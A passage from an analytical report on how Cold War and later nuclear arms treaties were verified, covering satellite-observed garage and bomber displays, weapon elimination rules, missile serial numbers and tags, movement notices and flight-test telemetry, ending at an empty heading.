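Morić and Korda estimate that these fins are about 30 centimetres long. In high-resolution commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a fin is one pixel long. A single pixel shows brightness but not shape, so an analyst cannot tell a fin from a stain or a panel. Morić and Korda think that sharper images could show the fins in good weather, particularly when the sun is low and shadows are long. American spy satellites can record details of 10 centimetres or smaller, as became clear in 2019 when President Donald Trump posted one of their pictures on Twitter. At that resolution a fin would be about three pixels long. In 2021 a commercial firm, Albedo, received a licence to sell similarly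 sharp images.

For now, people on the ground and in other aircraft can identify the bombers more easily than satellite analysts can. Scappatura and Tanter sorted all 76 active B-52Hs using published evidence, much of it photographs, and had high confidence in 75 of the results. Army Recognition's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bomber flies near Venezuela in U.S. show of force* (2025) reports that in 2025 an account on X identified a nuclear-capable bomber on a flight near Venezuela from the fins in an Air Force photograph. Anyone with a good camera can use the fins to see which aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, but the fins do not show whether an aircraft is carrying them, and the United States neither confirms nor denies this.

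The fins are also more an external mark than a functional difference, because removing one would not stop a bomber from delivering a nuclear weapon. A missing fin therefore indicates a real conversion only if other evidence shows that workers changed the equipment inside. Scappatura and Tanter write that Russian inspectors had long believed they could not confirm that certain American nuclear platforms had lost their nuclear capability. The dispute, which was never resolved, raised the question of how to verify changes to electronic systems without exposing secrets.

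Moscow's complaint deserves to be taken seriously, whatever the motives behind it. Cutting a bomb bay out of an aircraft is easy to demonstrate. But if a conversion depends on electronics, an inspector must know how the original system worked to judge whether it has been disabled, and the owner has good reasons not to explain that. New START also dropped one of START's safeguards. Morić and Korda note that it let nuclear and non-nuclear bombers share a base, as long as each side disclosed their numbers and locations. A monitor could then no longer tell the two kinds of aircraft apart by location.

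A conversion that leaves the airframe intact is also easier to undo. START banned turning a non-nuclear bomber back into a nuclear one, but the ban ended with the treaty. In June 2024, less than two years before New START was due to expire, both houses of the US Congress adopted amendments requiring the Air Force to restore nuclear capability to all the converted B-52Hs. Scappatura and Tanter warned that the United States might remove the visible identifiers from its aircraft, which would leave outsiders unable to tell how many it had restored.

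## How did opening garages and rolling out bombers work?

A satellite analyst can use a distinctive fin or launcher to identify a weapon only while the weapon is outdoors. Mobile missiles spend much of their time in garages, and their owners have good reason to hide them, since a missile is more likely to survive an attack if the enemy does not know where it is. But hiding missiles from enemy targeters also hides them from treaty monitors, who look at the same photographs. As a compromise, the owner could keep its weapons under cover most of the time but had to bring some of them into the open for a few hours when the other side asked.

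### From American shelters to Soviet garages

The United States first worked on this problem for its own MX missile. According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), American planners had been looking since the mid-1960s for somewhere safer than silos to put their ICBMs, and had decided to move the new MX among a large number of shelters. The initial plan, according to *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile* (1980) by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, was for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, with deployment starting in 1986. A Soviet planner who did not know which of a missile's 23 shelters was occupied would have had to attack them all.

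The arrangement also made the missiles hard to count, because 23 closed shelters that could conceal one missile could also conceal two. The design therefore included view ports, which crews could uncover so that satellites could photograph the inside. In any group of 23 shelters, an analyst should have seen one missile and 22 empty spaces. Uncovering the ports would also have revealed the missile's location to Soviet targeters, so the crew would have had to move it again.

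GAO's *The MX Weapon System* judged that the ports appeared unnecessary, because the plan's main method of verification should already prevent anyone from deploying extra missiles undetected. That may have been technically right, but the verification had to satisfy Soviet analysts. President Reagan abandoned the shelter plan in October 1981, so nobody ever tried the ports.

By 1987 negotiators were worried about Soviet mobile missiles. The INF Treaty abolished the truck-mounted SS-20 but did not cover the longer-range SS-25 ICBM. According to The Moscow Times (2012), American inspectors had to be sure that nobody was hiding a banned SS-20 inside a slightly larger SS-25. In his message sending the treaty to the Senate, reproduced in FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, Reagan reported that the two governments had also agreed on cooperative measures to help national technical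 means. These included displays at bases for road-mobile ICBMs, which in practice meant the SS-25.

Such a display could expose the wrong kind of launcher in an SS-25 garage but not the contents of a closed canister, the tube in which the missile travels, so checking for disguised SS-20s still required inspectors. In 1991 START adopted these displays and extended them to missile trains and bombers.

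### A request, hour by hour

Under Article XII of START, in the US State Department text, each side could make up to seven requests a year for displays of all kinds, with no more than two for the same base. American officials who wanted to look at a Soviet base for road-mobile missiles sent their request through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. According to the State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the request had to name the base and the restricted areas they wanted to see, meaning the compounds where the launchers were based.

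The areas all had to belong to one base, and no more than a tenth of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers could be based in them combined. If the Soviet Union had 288 launchers, the limit would be 28.8, so a request could cover three areas with nine launchers each, but not four.

Soviet crews then had 12 hours to open the roofs of all the garages in the named areas and put each launcher either beside its garage or halfway out of it. They could not use concealment, and they had to keep the roofs open until 18 hours after the request.

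A crew that used all of its preparation time therefore left six hours for satellites to observe the display. The requesting side chose when to make the request, so it could fit those hours to its satellites' orbits and to daylight. A request made at 10 p.m. local time would produce a display that began by 10 a.m. the next day and lasted until 4 p.m. Article XII did not entitle the requesting side to a repeat display if cloud covered the base, though radar satellites could still have collected images.

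The owner could cancel a display only because of circumstances beyond its control. It had to report the cancellation within 12 hours, give its reasons and, if possible, say roughly when a new display could take place. A cancelled display did not count as one of the seven requests.

A side could not request a display at a base it had chosen for inspection until the inspectors had left, and it could not send inspectors to a base that was preparing a display. American officials therefore could not use a display to keep launchers in view while an inspection team was on its way.

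The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* (FAS), the American government's commentary on the treaty, notes that the rule in effect required owners to build garages with roofs that opened. Moscow probably had to change little, because SS-25 garages already had sliding roofs through which a crew could fire the missile. In practice only the United States could ask for garage displays, since it had no mobile ICBMs in service, but either side could ask to see the other's bombers.

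START required the parties to open the roofs of garages but not the doors of working silos, which monitors could already count with the doors shut. Later proposals have suggested opening the silo doors as well.

### What an open roof showed

Opening the garages was informative because START allowed each restricted area garages only for its declared launchers and kept the area small enough to fit in a single satellite image.

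In an area listed with nine launchers, open roofs let an analyst count every launcher in the garages. Seven launchers and two empty garages would be consistent with the declaration, because two launchers might be on patrol, but ten launchers would contradict it.

A tenth launcher would have no garage of its own. On an ordinary day, the owner could put it in the garage of a launcher that was away, and satellite images would show nothing wrong. During a display, it would have to stand in the open beside the other nine, unless at least one of the ten was away.

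### The chance of catching a cheat

The value of seven requests a year depends on the number of areas and how many hold something undeclared. Suppose there are 32 restricted areas with nine declared launchers each, for the 288 in the earlier example. Four of the areas, chosen at random, also hold one undeclared launcher each.

If four of the 32 areas each have an extra launcher, a single request covering three areas has a 34 per cent chance of including at least one of the four (1 − 28/32 × 27/31 × 26/30). If all seven requests in a year are for different areas, monitors see 21 areas and miss 11. The owner then escapes detection only if all four extra launchers are in those 11 areas, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent (11/32 × 10/31 × 9/30 × 8/29).

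That figure rests on several generous assumptions. The first is that monitors use the whole year's requests on road-mobile missiles. If they kept three requests for bombers and trains, they would see only 12 areas, and the chance would fall to 87 per cent.

The owner can also choose where to put its extra launchers. Suppose the 32 areas are split evenly among eight bases, and the owner puts all four extra launchers at one base. Because a request can cover only one base, a single request has one chance in eight of finding them, and seven requests at seven different bases have seven chances in eight. Spreading the launchers across bases would make the violation easier to find, so an owner who understood the rules would probably concentrate them, although a base with four extra launchers would also be more likely to attract attention in other ways.

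### Patrols and warning time

Article XII of START required a display only of launchers in the named areas, so crews did not have to call back those on patrol. The treaty set no limit on how many road-mobile launchers could be out on routine movements within their deployment area, and the owner did not have to report these movements. The largest assumption in treating a display as a full count is that every launcher was present when the roofs opened.

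Patrols weaken the test even if nobody is trying to hide anything on the day of the request. An area with nine declared launchers and one undeclared one will be seen to exceed its declared number only if all ten are there. If each launcher is away one day in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are there is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. These absences lower the chance that a single request finds a violation from 34 to 13 per cent, and the chance over 21 areas from 99 to 65 per cent.

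Twelve hours' warning also allowed deliberate evasion, because nothing in Article XII stopped a crew from driving the extra launcher out after the request arrived and calling the trip a routine movement. A circular deployment area of the largest permitted size would have a radius of about 200 kilometres, so a launcher averaging 20 kilometres an hour could drive from the centre to the edge in ten hours. If the owner did this every time, its chance of being caught by the display alone would be close to zero.

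The display would still make the evasion harder. The requesting side chose the base and the hour, so it knew in advance which roads to watch and when. Repeated departures soon after requests would form a pattern. More importantly, analysts could add a launcher seen on the road to those in the compounds. START allowed only one base for road-mobile missiles in each deployment area, which the commentary describes as the simplest way to avoid questions about which base a launcher belonged to. The base in this example, with 27 launchers in three areas, was small enough for one request to cover all of it. If analysts saw 27 launchers beside their garages and another on a forest road nearby, the base had at least 28, and the owner would have had to show that earlier notices accounted for the extra one.

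The calculation of 99 per cent is best read as the most that a year of displays could achieve. The real figure depended on how well satellites could search the surrounding countryside during the same few hours. A count made on one day, with all the roofs open, was more reliable than several counts of single areas on different days, because a launcher could have moved between areas from one count to the next.

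Exercises created another gap. Either side could send mobile missiles out from their bases on exercises of up to 30 days, at most twice in two calendar years. The other side could not request displays at those bases until the exercise ended, but could then send inspectors to up to 40 per cent of them.

In a crisis, a government could go further and declare an operational dispersal, which had no time limit and let it suspend displays, inspections and most notices. According to the FAS text, both sides refused to restrict these dispersals because the survival of their forces might depend on them, but agreed they would be rare. Displays could therefore stop when each government would most want to know what the other was doing. After the dispersal ended, the other side had 30 days to submit as many as two extra requests.

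### Trains and bombers

For missile trains, a request could cover up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any one rail garrison. The crew had to bring the whole train out of its shed and leave it within the garrison. START required every train carrying a given type of missile to have the same standard make-up, so an analyst could compare the railcars in a photograph with the declared set. If part of a train was leaving for maintenance and could not return within the 12 hours allowed for preparing a display, the owner had to give at least three hours' notice, because a train with missing cars might otherwise have looked like a violation.

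Article XII mistakenly required each side to identify parking sites by the designations in an annex to the data base. The negotiators had removed those designations late in the talks to keep site locations out of public documents. According to the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, the two delegations fixed this in December 1991 by agreeing to include a designation for each site in the first update of the data.

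A request to display bombers covered a whole air base. The country receiving it had to move all heavy bombers at the base out of their hangars, along with former bombers used for other work, which might look much the same from above. It could leave inside any aircraft that crews could not readily move because of maintenance or operations, but it had to report their number, type and category within 12 hours of the request.

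Suppose a base had 20 declared bombers and its owner reported three indoors for maintenance. If a satellite photographed 16, one bomber was unaccounted for and was probably flying or visiting another base. If it photographed 19, the total of 22 would have needed an explanation. Satellites could not confirm that the three indoors were immobile, or that there were only three. But the other side could name the base for inspection once the display was over, so an owner who had used the maintenance exception to hide aircraft would have risked exposure soon afterwards.

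The seven requests covered bombers as well as mobile missiles, and each request could ask for only one kind of display. Once a year, after a notified bomber exercise, the other side could request an extra display at one of the air bases that had taken part. The protocol on notifications also let either side ask to see a special purpose submarine in a named port. A side that converted a missile submarine's launchers under a roof had to tell the other side within 24 hours of the submarine leaving the building.

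No public record appears to show how many displays either government requested under START. Thomson's 1992 Los Alamos report, *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, describes displays as one part of a system that also had 82 types of notification and 12 types of on-site inspection. It was written before the treaty took effect, so it covers only the rules. Each side could carry out up to 15 inspections a year to check updated data, about twice the number of displays it could request, and inspectors could enter buildings, so monitors may well have used displays sparingly. Even unused, the right to request displays may have discouraged cheating, because the other side had to be ready to open any base at 12 hours' notice, but this effect can't be measured from the treaty.

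### Scrapping weapons in view of satellites

START also required each side to destroy weapons in ways that satellites could follow. Crews had long blown up old silos and filled the holes with dirt, but a quickly filled hole is hard to tell from one that was never deep. *START I*, an American legal analysis of the treaty's rules on scrapping weapons, explains how the new procedure dealt with this problem.

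The silo's owner announced the work at least 30 days ahead and moved missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away, to make the work clear to observers. The work formally began when the crew opened or removed the silo door. They then had to dig out the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blow it up to a depth of at least six. They could smooth the sides of the hole for safety, but had to leave it visible until 90 days after the time allowed for the work had ended, and only then could they fill it with earth. The silo counted as containing a missile until the digging or blasting was finished. The treaty gave the other side no right to inspect this work because satellites could monitor it.

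To eliminate a bomber, the crew first cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not a joint, so that mechanics could not simply bolt it back on. They then removed the wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two where the wings had been attached. The bomber stopped counting as soon as the tail was off, and the crew had 60 days to finish the work. The pieces had to lie in the open for another 90 days unless inspectors came sooner.

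Inspectors could attend the start of the scrapping if the bomber was a cruise-missile carrier, because scrapping one removed eight or ten warheads from the owner's total and a satellite might not have been able to confirm the bomber's type. They did not stay for the rest, since cutting up a bomber takes a long time and satellites could watch the remaining steps once inspectors had identified the aircraft.

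Submarines had to stay in view while their missile tubes were removed. If crews cut out the tubes without removing the entire missile section, the boat also had to remain visible for ten days after the owner reported the work complete. Otherwise a shipyard might have left the supporting ribs in place, or started rebuilding the compartment before the other side had looked at it. Crews had to take down garages, destroy their foundations, and leave the remains visible for 90 days or until an inspection.

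Experience partly shaped the rules on mobile launchers. The INF text published by the Reagan Library (1987) lists the SS-23 among the shorter-range missiles that the treaty abolished. Soviet crews shortened the SS-23's launch vehicles as the treaty required, but later welded sections back on to some of them. The motive may have been harmless, since Moscow wanted to reuse its military vehicles for civilian work. But from above, a vehicle restored to its original length looks more like a launcher than a shortened one does.

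To eliminate a truck-mounted missile launcher, START required crews to destroy the machinery that raised and fired the missile and to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis. The treaty banned them from reattaching the pieces, but the owner could use the shortened truck for other purposes. The rule for missile trains was stricter, and crews had to cut the railcar in half. Inspectors had the right to watch both kinds of launcher being destroyed, because a shortened truck could be driven away and repaired, unlike a silo excavated to a depth of eight metres.

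## What did serial numbers and movement notices add?

An open garage shows how many launchers a base has on one day, but not which missiles they carry, so analysts could count the same missile twice at different bases. A country with hidden, undeclared missiles could also bring one in whenever a declared missile left for repair. Each base would then have the declared number at every check, even though the country had more missiles in total.

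START required each side to number its missiles for mobile launchers and report where each one was. The reasoning predates the treaty. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) pointed out that a ban is easier to check than a cap, because one sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. They proposed making exactly as many tags as a treaty allowed missiles and attaching one to each missile. The cap then becomes a ban on untagged missiles, so an inspector who finds one has evidence of a violation without knowing how many other missiles there are.

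In their example, a state has put 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of finding any particular missile within it. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰), however many legal missiles the treaty allows. With only ten untagged missiles, the chance would fall to about 15 per cent. START inspectors went to particular sites rather than searching the countryside at random.

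### One missile, from factory to scrapping

The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* defines a unique identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applies using its own technology. In practice, this was an ordinary factory serial number.

A missile built at Votkinsk, the factory about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow that made the SS-25, would have had serial numbers on both its first stage and its canister. Russia would have told the United States which numbers belonged together, and could not have changed the numbers afterwards.

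American monitors, never more than 30 of them, watched the factory exit around the clock, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the operation. Their Russian escorts told them each missile's number before the missile reached the gate. The monitors then measured and inspected the canister and recorded the number. They could not X-ray the contents, although the INF Treaty had allowed that.

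After the missile left the factory, Russia had to report the missile's movements through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets a deadline for each kind of notice.

| Event | When the notice was due | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| A missile not on a launcher moves between sites | Within 48 hours of the end of the trip | Both sites, dates, means of transport, identifier |
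| A launcher and its missile leave for another base | At least 24 hours before | Origin, destination, date |
| They arrive | Within 48 hours | Identifier, and the route as described below |
| An exercise dispersal begins | Within 18 hours | The bases taking part and the starting time |
| The exercise ends | Within 8 hours | How many launchers had not yet returned to each compound |

When a road-mobile launcher travelled cross-country outside its deployment area, the arrival notice had to give its position, with date and time, for at least every fourth day of the journey. Analysts could compare these positions with satellite images they already had.

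Inspectors could read a missile's serial number when they visited its base, and after an exercise they could also check that the missiles coming back were the ones that belonged there. The escort chose where inspectors stood to read the number. If the original number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a part of the surface they could see.

The missile might eventually be fired in a flight test or scrapped. According to the American legal analysis *START I*, the owner gave 30 days' notice of scrapping so that the other side could send inspectors. They read the serial number and watched the crew destroy the missile. The crew had to burn or blow up the rocket stages unless it had already liquefied and removed the solid fuel. The missile then no longer counted under the treaty, and its owner had to report the change within five days.

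### What a wrong number could prove

An inspector who read a serial number that was not in the declared data would have strong evidence of an undeclared missile. If the number belonged to a missile listed at another base, the owner would have to point to a movement notice. A missile's absence was weaker evidence, because the missile might be out on patrol.

The obvious way to cheat was to give a hidden missile the serial number of a declared one. Since the data tied each number to one place, the hidden missile could appear safely only at the declared missile's base, and only while the declared missile was out of sight. If the hidden missile needed work at a declared repair plant, the owner would have to report that the declared missile had gone there, and keep that missile out of sight until the hidden one came back. An owner might manage this for two or three missiles, but doing it for 50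 would take a great many people to keep the false records consistent.

The owner would also need an extra missile to put the copied number on. While the Americans were counting every missile that left Votkinsk, an extra one had to come from a secret factory or from stock built before the counting started.

Serial numbers were least useful for missiles that already existed when the two sides signed START, because only the canisters of those missiles had to carry an identifier. Soviet negotiators said they did not know the first-stage numbers with much certainty and that opening the canisters to look was an unacceptable burden. They also treated a missile and its canister as inseparable. An inspector could therefore identify an old canister but could not verify which missile was inside.

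### Tags that were harder to copy

American laboratories had spent years developing tags that would have been much harder to copy. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006), a briefing by a former manager of the work at the Energy Department, puts the cost at $30 million over six years. The designers assumed that a cheat would have an unlimited budget and that no inspector would be present.

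One of the main designs was the reflective particle tag, from Sandia National Laboratories. Tolk writes in *Reflective particle technology for identification of critical components* that Sandia designed it to resist copying and transfer even if a determined adversary had it for years. Hill and colleagues (1994) describe how it worked in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency. A technician applied a patch of clear plastic containing flakes of hematite, an iron oxide, directly to the missile. The flakes settled at random angles, so a forger would have had to reproduce the angle of every flake. An electronic reader lit the patch from 20 directions and recorded an image from each. At the next inspection the reader repeated the process, and a computer measured how well the new images matched the old ones.

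According to Fuller, another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, defeated the first version of the tag in about 1988 or 1989 in a test for the American Joint Staff. The United States was demonstrating the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989, possibly after its own experts had learned how to beat it. The Energy Department then had several laboratories develop competing designs and other laboratories try to defeat them.

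Two designs passed, an improved particle tag and an ultrasonic one. The ultrasonic tag recorded the pattern of sound reflected by random irregularities inside the casing, so nothing had to be added to the missile. Fuller says the Pentagon prepared both for use. Hill and colleagues, whose company did much of the testing, are less positive about the ultrasonic tag. Its reader too often classified two readings from the same spot as coming from different places, and the Defense Nuclear Agency did not develop it further. Such an error would have made an honest owner look as if it had swapped a missile.

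In the end the treaty used serial numbers that the owner supplied and applied itself. Fuller did not know why, but thought that one or both governments might have found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or that the numbers might have been chosen for political convenience. Intrusiveness seems a likely reason, because a government would have had to let a rival's technicians attach material to its missiles or hold instruments against them. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues expect similar objections to tags on warheads, and revive a Sandia idea from the early 1990s for a tag that is separate from the weapon.

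Plain serial numbers were probably good enough for START as long as someone independently counted new missiles. Without that count, the other side has less protection against copied numbers, and the same problem would arise with serial numbers on AI chips.

### The watch at the factory gate

Satellites could not read serial numbers, so cooperation without inspection was not enough to verify them. Inspectors from the other side had to check them in person at a base or factory gate.

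Factory monitoring began under the INF Treaty to confirm that both sides had stopped assembling the banned missiles. American monitors went to Votkinsk, which had made the SS-20, and Soviet monitors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the Pershing II. Under START, American monitoring began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers had assembled the SS-24. Monitoring at Pavlograd lasted only until May.

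Magna was not a START site. The United States had no mobile ICBMs, but according to the Congressional Research Service it classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile so that Moscow would also have a factory to monitor. That factory was at Promontory, Utah, but Russia never set up monitoring there, and its right to do so ended in April 2001, after the United States had stopped producing the missile. Russian monitors left Magna the following month, when INF inspections ended, and from then on only the Americans were monitoring a factory. Moscow understandably came to dislike the arrangement. Just before START expired in December 2009, RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that the Americans had left Votkinsk and that Russia wanted no factory monitoring in the next treaty.

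Movement notices were more useful for satellite monitoring than serial numbers were. A day's warning that launchers were about to leave one base for another gave analysts time to point cameras at both bases. Fetter and Garwin had suggested going further, with a tag that recorded its own movements. If one side's satellite detected a missile on a highway, that side could later check the record to see whether a tagged missile had been there at that time. START did not include such a tag.

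### Numbers on everything

The loss of monitoring at Votkinsk alarmed some Republicans in Congress. The Washington Times (2009) quoted one Senate aide as saying that Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles, and another as saying, "You can't count mobile missiles from space." The second aide was right, at least about missiles under cover, but the first was probably exaggerating the immediate danger. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. At that rate, adding 100 missiles would have taken about 15 years. Satellites might also have detected faster production.

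New START replaced the monitors with a requirement that Russia and the United States each give notice 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's commentary, says that such notices help each side follow missile movements with its satellites. Each side could use satellites to check an announced departure, but could easily miss an unannounced one.

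The new treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also extended numbering to many more weapons by requiring a unique identifier on every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. The owner also had to copy each deployed missile's number onto or near its launcher. START had not let inspectors read the numbers of mobile-type missiles in silos, because crews would have had to lift the missiles out. The copy let inspectors read a number without removing the missile, though a number beside a silo is weaker evidence than one on the missile. Inspectors could read the numbers of spare missiles at the site and of the bombers and deployed missiles they chose to inspect.

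Serial numbers mattered more for spare missiles, those not on launchers, because New START did not limit them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says that labelling these missiles and keeping them at specified sites was meant to reduce concern about hidden stocks.

Critics objected that Russia supplied the list of numbers, so the United States could not be sure that each was unique. They also feared that Russia could add extra missiles to those returning from an exercise, because New START had dropped the exercise notices and the inspections that followed. American negotiators replied that they could still follow each missile from production to destruction, since inspectors would check the numbers at bases. The critics were right that the checks against duplicate numbers had become weaker. But the United States had counted new missiles at Votkinsk for about 20 years,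 and Russia would have had to build any hidden force from a small annual output.

The two sides exchanged over 1,700 notices in New START's first 11 months. By the first data release after the treaty's 2021 extension, the total had reached 21,727, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by then, about one for every 66 notices, so inspectors could have directly tested only a small share of them. But each inspection could check many earlier notices at once, because a base's current list was the result of all of them.

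When Russia suspended New START on 28 February 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required, according to the State Department (2023). The two sides had exchanged nearly 860 notices in the roughly six months before the 2021 count. At that rate, the total would have reached about 25,000 by the time Russia stopped. The United States continued to notify Russia of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, but those notices do not track individual missiles. Each missile Russia moved after February 2023 made the American copy of the list a little less accurate.

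## Why did rivals share data from missile flight tests?

A serial number lets monitors follow a missile from factory to base, but it does not show how many warheads the missile could carry or how heavy they could be. The best evidence of that comes from flight tests. During a test, instruments on the missile measure its acceleration, engine pressure and much else. The missile radios these readings, called telemetry, to the ground, so the engineers still have them if it crashes. Anyone with an antenna in the right place can also record the signals.

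The United States went to some trouble to intercept telemetry, the readings a missile transmits during a flight test. The Space Review describes Shemya, a remote Alaskan island, as a major Cold War site for this work. A government could keep others from reading its signals by encrypting them, and the Soviet Union did this several times in the 1970s. In 1991, the two countries agreed in START to broadcast the readings unencrypted, with a few exceptions, and to send each other recordings of them.

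According to the Congressional Research Service, telemetry could show a missile's launch weight and throw-weight, how long its fuel burned, and how many times it manoeuvred to release a reentry vehicle, the cone that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere.

### From acceleration to weight

Analysts work out weights from Newton's second law, a = F/m, where acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. If the thrust stays the same and the acceleration increases, the missile must have become lighter. The following example uses an imaginary missile.

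Suppose a missile's last boosting stage produces 200,000 newtons of thrust and, just before the stage shuts down, the missile is accelerating at 40 metres per second squared. Its mass is then 200,000 ÷ 40 = 5,000 kilograms. If the burnt-out stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the remaining 4,000 kilograms are the missile's throw-weight. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, SALT II defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the platform that aims and releases them, and any decoys with their release gear.

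The boosting stage then falls away, and the platform continues under its own small engine. If this engine pushes with a steady 8,000 newtons, the 4,000-kilogram platform accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. When the platform releases a 300-kilogram reentry vehicle, the same force acts on only 3,700 kilograms, and the acceleration rises by about 8 per cent.

| Reentry vehicles released | Mass left (kg) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jump |
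|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 2.00 | |
| 1 | 3,700 | 2.16 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 3,400 | 2.35 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 3,100 | 2.58 | 9.7% |

Each step in the acceleration curve is one release, so an analyst can count the reentry vehicles by counting the steps. Between steps the curve climbs slowly as the platform burns fuel. The size of a step also gives the weight of the object released. At the first step, the platform loses 7.5 per cent of its mass, or 300 kilograms out of 4,000. This weight mattered under START, which used the lightest tested warhead to set a minimum warhead count for new single-warhead missiles.

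Real flights are harder to interpret, because the platform may stop its engine, turn and start again between releases. It can also make the manoeuvres for a release without releasing anything. The curve then has no step, and analysts have to recognise the manoeuvre itself. SALT II limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test to the largest number of reentry vehicles already tested on that type of missile, whether or not the platform released anything. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count, as long as they looked different from those for releasing reentry vehicles.

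Acceleration data alone give only the ratio of thrust to mass. A 4,000-newton engine pushing 2,000 kilograms produces the same acceleration curve as an 8,000-newton engine pushing 4,000 kilograms. An analyst needs at least one absolute figure, such as a thrust or a known weight, and any error in it affects the result. If the analyst in the example overestimated the last stage's thrust by 10 per cent, the throw-weight would come out at 4,500 kilograms instead of 4,000. START classed any ICBM with a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms as heavy and banned new heavy types, so a legal new missile would have looked like a violation.

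Small errors also added up across a missile force. START capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes, according to the US State Department text. If a government had understated the throw-weight of 300 missiles like the one in the example by 10 per cent, it would have hidden 120 tonnes, the throw-weight of 30 such missiles.

Flight tests were less useful for determining how many warheads deployed missiles carried. According to SALT II, the American Minuteman III had flown with seven reentry vehicles, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three. A joint summit statement of December 1987 counted the Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, as having seven warheads, while START counted it as having only three. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow had given an assurance in a December 1990 letter that only front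 ends with three reentry vehicles existed. Each side therefore needed declarations and inspections as well as telemetry to establish how many warheads a missile carried.

### The quarrel over coded signals

SALT II contained several limits that satellites could not check. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be light. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an existing type. For a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, that is 200 kilograms, less than the weight of one reentry vehicle. Some missiles with a single reentry vehicle also had to devote at least half of their throw-weight to it, which left less room to add others later.

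The Soviet Union was already encoding signals from some of its missile tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports a charge that it had encoded telemetry from the SS-20, whose range was too short to be covered by the SALT limits. American analysts decoded signals from the missile and concluded that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, the SS-20 could have reached intercontinental range.

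Critics called the encoding a violation of the 1972 Interim Agreement, but that argument seems weak, because the agreement limited launchers for intercontinental missiles and banned only concealment that made those limits harder to check. The episode does show why telemetry mattered. The same missile could be covered by a treaty or not depending on what filled its tanks, and a photograph would not show the difference.

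In July 1978, Soviet crews used a complex code to hide the signals from warheads in tests over the Pacific. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* called this perhaps the most difficult problem left in the SALT II talks. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, wanted a complete ban on encoding, but the press report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* says that some government aides accused him of exaggerating the data's importance and making a treaty less likely.

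The two foreign ministers took up the question in December. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reported telling Andrei Gromyko that the "29 July practice", evidently one of the Pacific tests, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him, and said he would recommend the modified wording to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. Vance seems to have found Gromyko's silence useful, but it committed Moscow to very little. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press report, American officials found that the Soviet Union had encoded data from a test of its heaviest ICBM, the SS-18, while Vance was at the talks.

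The final text let each side encode its telemetry unless this impeded verification of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service points out that the treaty did not specify which data were needed for verification, so the country testing the missile decided what it could encode.

The treaty limited throw-weight, reentry-vehicle weight and the number of release manoeuvres, so a government that encoded all its acceleration readings would have broken it. One American negotiator, who could not support the treaty, overstated the problem when he later called the treaty's rule on encoding a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said Moscow promised not to encode information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include what Washington wanted to know in those provisions.

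The rule was weak mainly because the other side could not easily prove a violation. American analysts could not show that an encoded channel mattered without knowing what was in it. An outsider would have the same problem if an AI company chose which of its chip usage records to release. American officials could have told Moscow which channels they needed, but that might have revealed how much their listening stations could already pick up.

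Listening also became harder early in 1979, when the United States lost its listening posts in Iran after the revolution there. The posts had been close enough to the Soviet test range at Tyura-Tam to pick up signals from early in a flight, when a missile is still below the horizon for more distant stations. New listening posts could not have solved the problem of coded signals, which are as hard to decode nearby as far away.

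Encoding remained a grievance in the 1980s. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan cited it in 1986 when he abandoned the SALT II limits, along with an excess of launchers and the SS-25, which he called a second new type of ICBM. The encoding and SS-25 charges were closely connected, because whether the missile was a new type depended partly on its throw-weight, which analysts estimated from flight tests.

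### What START required instead

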